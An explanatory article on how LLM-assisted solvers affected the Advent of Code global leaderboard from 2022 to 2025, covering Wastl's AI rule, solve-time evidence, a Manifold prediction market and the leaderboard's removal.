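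People noticed AI on the leaderboard at once. In *advent of code day 4 camp cleanup*, the blogger tipa16384 (2022) described a "kerfuffle" on the event's Reddit forum over someone submitting correct answers within seconds. The blogger hadn't seen that bot but believed it tried its code on the puzzle's sample before submitting, then went on to part two. The blogger also tested GPT-3 on some puzzles from 2017, and it solved days 1 and 2 but could not do day 3 at all.

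The models of 2022 soon ran into the same limit on new puzzles. According to *ChatGPT does Advent of Code 2023*, ChatGPT struggled with days 3 and 5 of the 2022 event and probably solved nothing after that. The author complains that enthusiasts boasted about the early wins and went quiet when it began to fail.

### A rule that Wastl could not enforce

Heslin (2023) wrote in *ChatGPT and the Advent of Code Leaderboard* that most people on the Reddit forum seemed to think using ChatGPT for the leaderboard was unfair. He agreed, although he had earned all 400 stars up to then without ever being fast enough to rank. He thought that writing an algorithm as quickly as possible was rarely useful in real work, so fun was the only reason to race, and winning with ChatGPT took that away. People stayed up until midnight to compete, or got up at five or six in the morning if they lived in Europe.

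ChatGPT also made cheating easier, because anyone could now do it alone. Heslin points out that a cheat previously needed a friend who solved puzzles quickly and would hand over a working program.

By December 2023, Wastl had added a rule to the site's FAQ, asking people not to "use AI / LLMs (like GPT) to automatically solve a day's puzzles" until that day's leaderboards were full. "Automatically" meant having AI do most or all of the work, for example by giving it the puzzle text directly. Wastl wrote that the leaderboards were "for human competitors" and that people who wanted to race their AI solvers should do so elsewhere. The rule therefore didn't forbid small amounts of AI help during the race, or any use of AI after it. He added that he couldn't really stop people from using AI to help them, though he felt it made it harder to get better at programming.

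He couldn't enforce the rule on the leaderboard either, because the website receives only answers, not the programs that produced them. Heslin considered having the site reject any answer that arrived before a secret minimum time, set for each puzzle. Too long a minimum would exclude the fastest people, but if it were too short, a cheat could get the answer at once and wait to submit it. The AI user who guessed the minimum most closely would then win.

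*LLMs do Advent of Code 2024* later suggested that serious competitors should have to livestream their attempts, as video game speedrunners have begun to do. That would have conflicted with another of Wastl's requests, that people likely to score points not stream a solution until the leaderboard was full. Publishing a recording afterwards would avoid the conflict, but someone would have to watch it.

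In *Advent of Code's new AI/LLM policy*, a chat among Kotlin programmers, one participant wondered whether Wastl would hide text in the puzzles to confuse AI systems. *ChatGPT does Advent of Code 2023* reports that some people suspected he had already written the 2023 puzzles to defeat ChatGPT, which he denied.

### Seconds instead of minutes

The winner of the Day 1 puzzle in 2024, which was about two lists of location numbers, finished part one in 4 seconds and both parts in 9. A participant in a thread on the Straight Dope message board asked how anyone could read the instructions in 4 seconds, let alone type a program. According to a comment on the forum Hacker News, cited in the same thread, the winner had posted an AI-generated solution.

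Solves were fast on other days too. A commenter on Manifold compared the quickest solves on the first ten days of 2023 and 2024. The times below are sorted from shortest to longest.

| Rank among the ten days | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1m22s | 9s |
| 2 | 1m34s | 38s |
| 3 | 1m48s | 49s |
| 4 | 2m05s | 55s |
| 5 | 2m24s | 1m01s |
| 6 | 4m24s | 1m08s |
| 7 | 5m09s | 1m10s |
| 8 | 8m38s | 1m11s |
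| 9 | 8m45s | 1m42s |
| 10 | 10m04s | 1m57s |

The median fell from 3m24s in 2023 to just over a minute in 2024. Even the slowest of these days in 2024 had a faster winner than seven of the ten days in 2023.

Easier puzzles could explain some of this. *LLMs do Advent of Code 2024* suggests that Wastl might have made the tenth event easier on purpose. The leaderboard filled in under ten minutes on 13 days, up from 6, which fits that idea. But the count had varied a lot before AI could have had much effect, from 2 days in both 2018 and 2019 to 10 in 2020. Some of that variation may be due to the number of participants rather than difficulty, since a bigger field fills 100 places sooner and Wikipedia's article on Advent of Code reports that traffic grew by 50% in 2020.

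One AI user barely changes how long the leaderboard takes to fill, but many would shorten that time. If 40 of the 100 places go to fast AI users, the leaderboard fills when the 60th person without AI finishes, instead of the 100th. The count of 13 days could therefore reflect an easier year, widespread AI use, or both.

The winning times are better evidence. A person can't read even an easy puzzle and type an answer in 4 seconds. This settles day 1 but not the other days, since a very good competitor might finish an easy puzzle in about a minute.

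The top of the leaderboard also changed more in 2024 than it had the year before. Six of the top ten in Advent of Code's 2022 ranking were in the top ten again in 2023, but none of the 2023 top ten stayed there in 2024. Eight of them were still in the top hundred, the best in 17th place with about half the previous year's points. Nobody in the 2024 top ten had been in the 2023 top hundred, at least under the same name.

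An easier year should have made the regulars faster too, so it doesn't explain why newcomers overtook all of them at once. Some regulars may have skipped days, and some newcomers may have been very good, so the ranking can't show that any particular person used AI. But the ranking and the day 1 time together make it unlikely that easier puzzles explain the whole change.

Few people admitted to using AI to get a place. One who did, jackpal, usually waited ten minutes before starting, but on day 23 accidentally submitted too early and came 8th on part one with Gemini's help. jackpal wrote, "Sorry, humans!" Waiting ten minutes was considerate but less strict than Wastl's rule, because the leaderboard took at least ten minutes to fill on 11 of the first 24 days.

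Others kept their solvers off the leaderboard. In *advent of code 2024 the first week*, tipa16384 (2024) describes a Reddit user's program that needed only the puzzle description. It prompted a model for test cases and then for code that passed them, and kept adding tests and code until it had a solution, usually within a couple of minutes. tipa16384 thought the program would have made the leaderboard without human involvement if its owner had been willing to cheat.

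### A market that excluded the fastest days

That same December, Manifold user 0x413124 asked whether an AI would place in the top ten on any of the first 24 days of the 2024 event. The market would resolve YES if someone "legibly claims" to have placed in the top ten for both stars of a day. The solution had to come directly from an LLM given the puzzle statement, or consist of code written entirely by an AI coding assistant. 0x413124 excluded days when the fastest solve of both parts took less than three minutes, calling them "unrepresentative and too noisy".

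The cutoff looked reasonable based on 2023, when it would have removed five of the first ten days. In 2024 it removed all ten, because the longest winning time in the table is 1m57s, more than a minute under the cutoff. Only days 11 to 24 could still produce a YES.

One user asked whether the rule would exclude the days on which AI succeeded. 0x413124 replied "Potentially yes" and explained that the aim was to consider only problems with some minimum complexity. But winning times don't measure complexity when AI is competing, because a complicated puzzle that a model solves in 40 seconds looks the same as a trivial one.

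Another commenter went further and said the terms made YES practically impossible, unless every AI user held back on purpose or one model succeeded after a lot of prompting while all the others failed. This overstates the problem a little. If a person won a hard day in three and a half minutes and a model finished in four after a few tries, the day would count and the model could be in the top ten. Still, YES required a model to be fast enough to beat nearly everyone, but neither it nor anyone else could be too fast.

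The market required a public claim, which made YES even less likely. Wastl had asked people to keep AI off the leaderboard until it was full, so anyone who came forward would be admitting they had ignored him. jackpal's admission would not have been enough, because the market covered both stars and jackpal came 135th on part two.

Commenters proposed two other measures of difficulty, the time of the hundredth solve and the number of people who had solved the puzzle after 24 hours. Either would be harder for one AI user to distort. A large group of AI users could still distort the hundredth time, as the arithmetic on fill times shows. The 24-hour count would make late puzzles look harder than they are, because people drop out as the month goes on.

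The price fell from 44% in an earlier copy of the Manifold page to 38% in a later one. Both copies include the comment listing the first ten days' times, so the traders could have known that none of those days would count. How 0x413124 resolved the market is unknown.

### The end of the global leaderboard

According to Wikipedia, Wastl announced on 22 October 2025 that the event would have 12 puzzles and no global leaderboard. His reason for the shorter calendar was his free time, as described earlier. The leaderboard was a fun feature in 2015, Wastl writes, but it had become an "ever-growing problem" and one of the largest sources of stress for him, for the site's infrastructure and for many users. He says some people had gone as far as DDoS attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working, and many others had wrongly concluded that they were worse programmers because their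 times didn't compare.

Wastl did not mention AI in that explanation, but commentators soon named it as a reason. *2025's 'Advent of Code; Event Chooses Tradition Over AI* (Cassel, 2025) presents the end of the leaderboard as one of several changes meant to discourage AI use, and cites a social media user who thought the leaderboard should have gone when LLMs arrived. The blog post *Advent of Code 2025* (sudo-ers, 2025) goes through Wastl's reasons and says that people took things too seriously, "using AI to solve" problems. Wastl himself wrote at that point that people went "way outside the spirit of the contest", and then mentioned the attacks.

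That phrase could well cover AI users, and Wastl removed the leaderboard after the year in which AI had most plainly disrupted it, so it's reasonable to think that AI added to the stress. But several of the problems he lists could have arisen without AI, and he had been willing to name AI in his 2023 rule. Participants also had older complaints about ranking by speed. In *How does the scoring work again*, another chat among Kotlin programmers, one person who already disliked the scoring because it penalises people who have a life hopes that Wastl will remove it now that others submit GPT answers in ten seconds. Wastl's account doesn't connect AI with the cut to 12 days.

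Competition continues on private leaderboards, whose organisers decide whether members may use AI. They can also set other rules, such as limits on programming language or running time. Wastl lets organisers share a read-only view of their leaderboard but asks people not to use it to build a new global ranking. Advent of Code (2026) again has no global leaderboard.

### The gym and the people who build solvers

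With no leaderboard to protect, Wastl replaced the 2023 rule with broader advice. He now answers "No" when asked whether people should use AI on the puzzles, and he asks whether someone who sent a friend to the gym in their place would expect to get stronger. The old rule was mainly for the benefit of other competitors, while the new advice is about what the person using the AI gets out of it, so it also applies to someone solving an old puzzle alone.

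People who enjoy building solvers can reply that they are exercising too, but at a different task. In *Advent of Code's new AI/LLM policy*, one participant recalled a program of several hundred lines that fetched each puzzle, passed it to ChatGPT, cleaned up and ran the code, and submitted the result. It could solve only the first two days or so. The participant was sure that its author had learned more from those two days than the participant had from solving the puzzles personally, but thought that writing such a program was a completely different problem and didn't belong on the leaderboard. Another participant expected that, if AI were allowed, people would compete to write the best puzzle-solving AI, which would be interesting in its own way.

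jackpal would have liked a separate leaderboard for people working with LLMs, and had started to learn what such a race would reward. Gemini took noticeably longer to write code with comments and long variable names, for instance, so jackpal told it to keep names short. Wastl has never offered a ranking of this kind. He suggests that people who want to practise prompting look for exercises designed for it.

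The argument from learning was stronger in 2022, when people had to write software around a model to make it solve even day 1 automatically. By December 2025, a ready-made agent could do the whole event from one simple prompt, without its user building anything.
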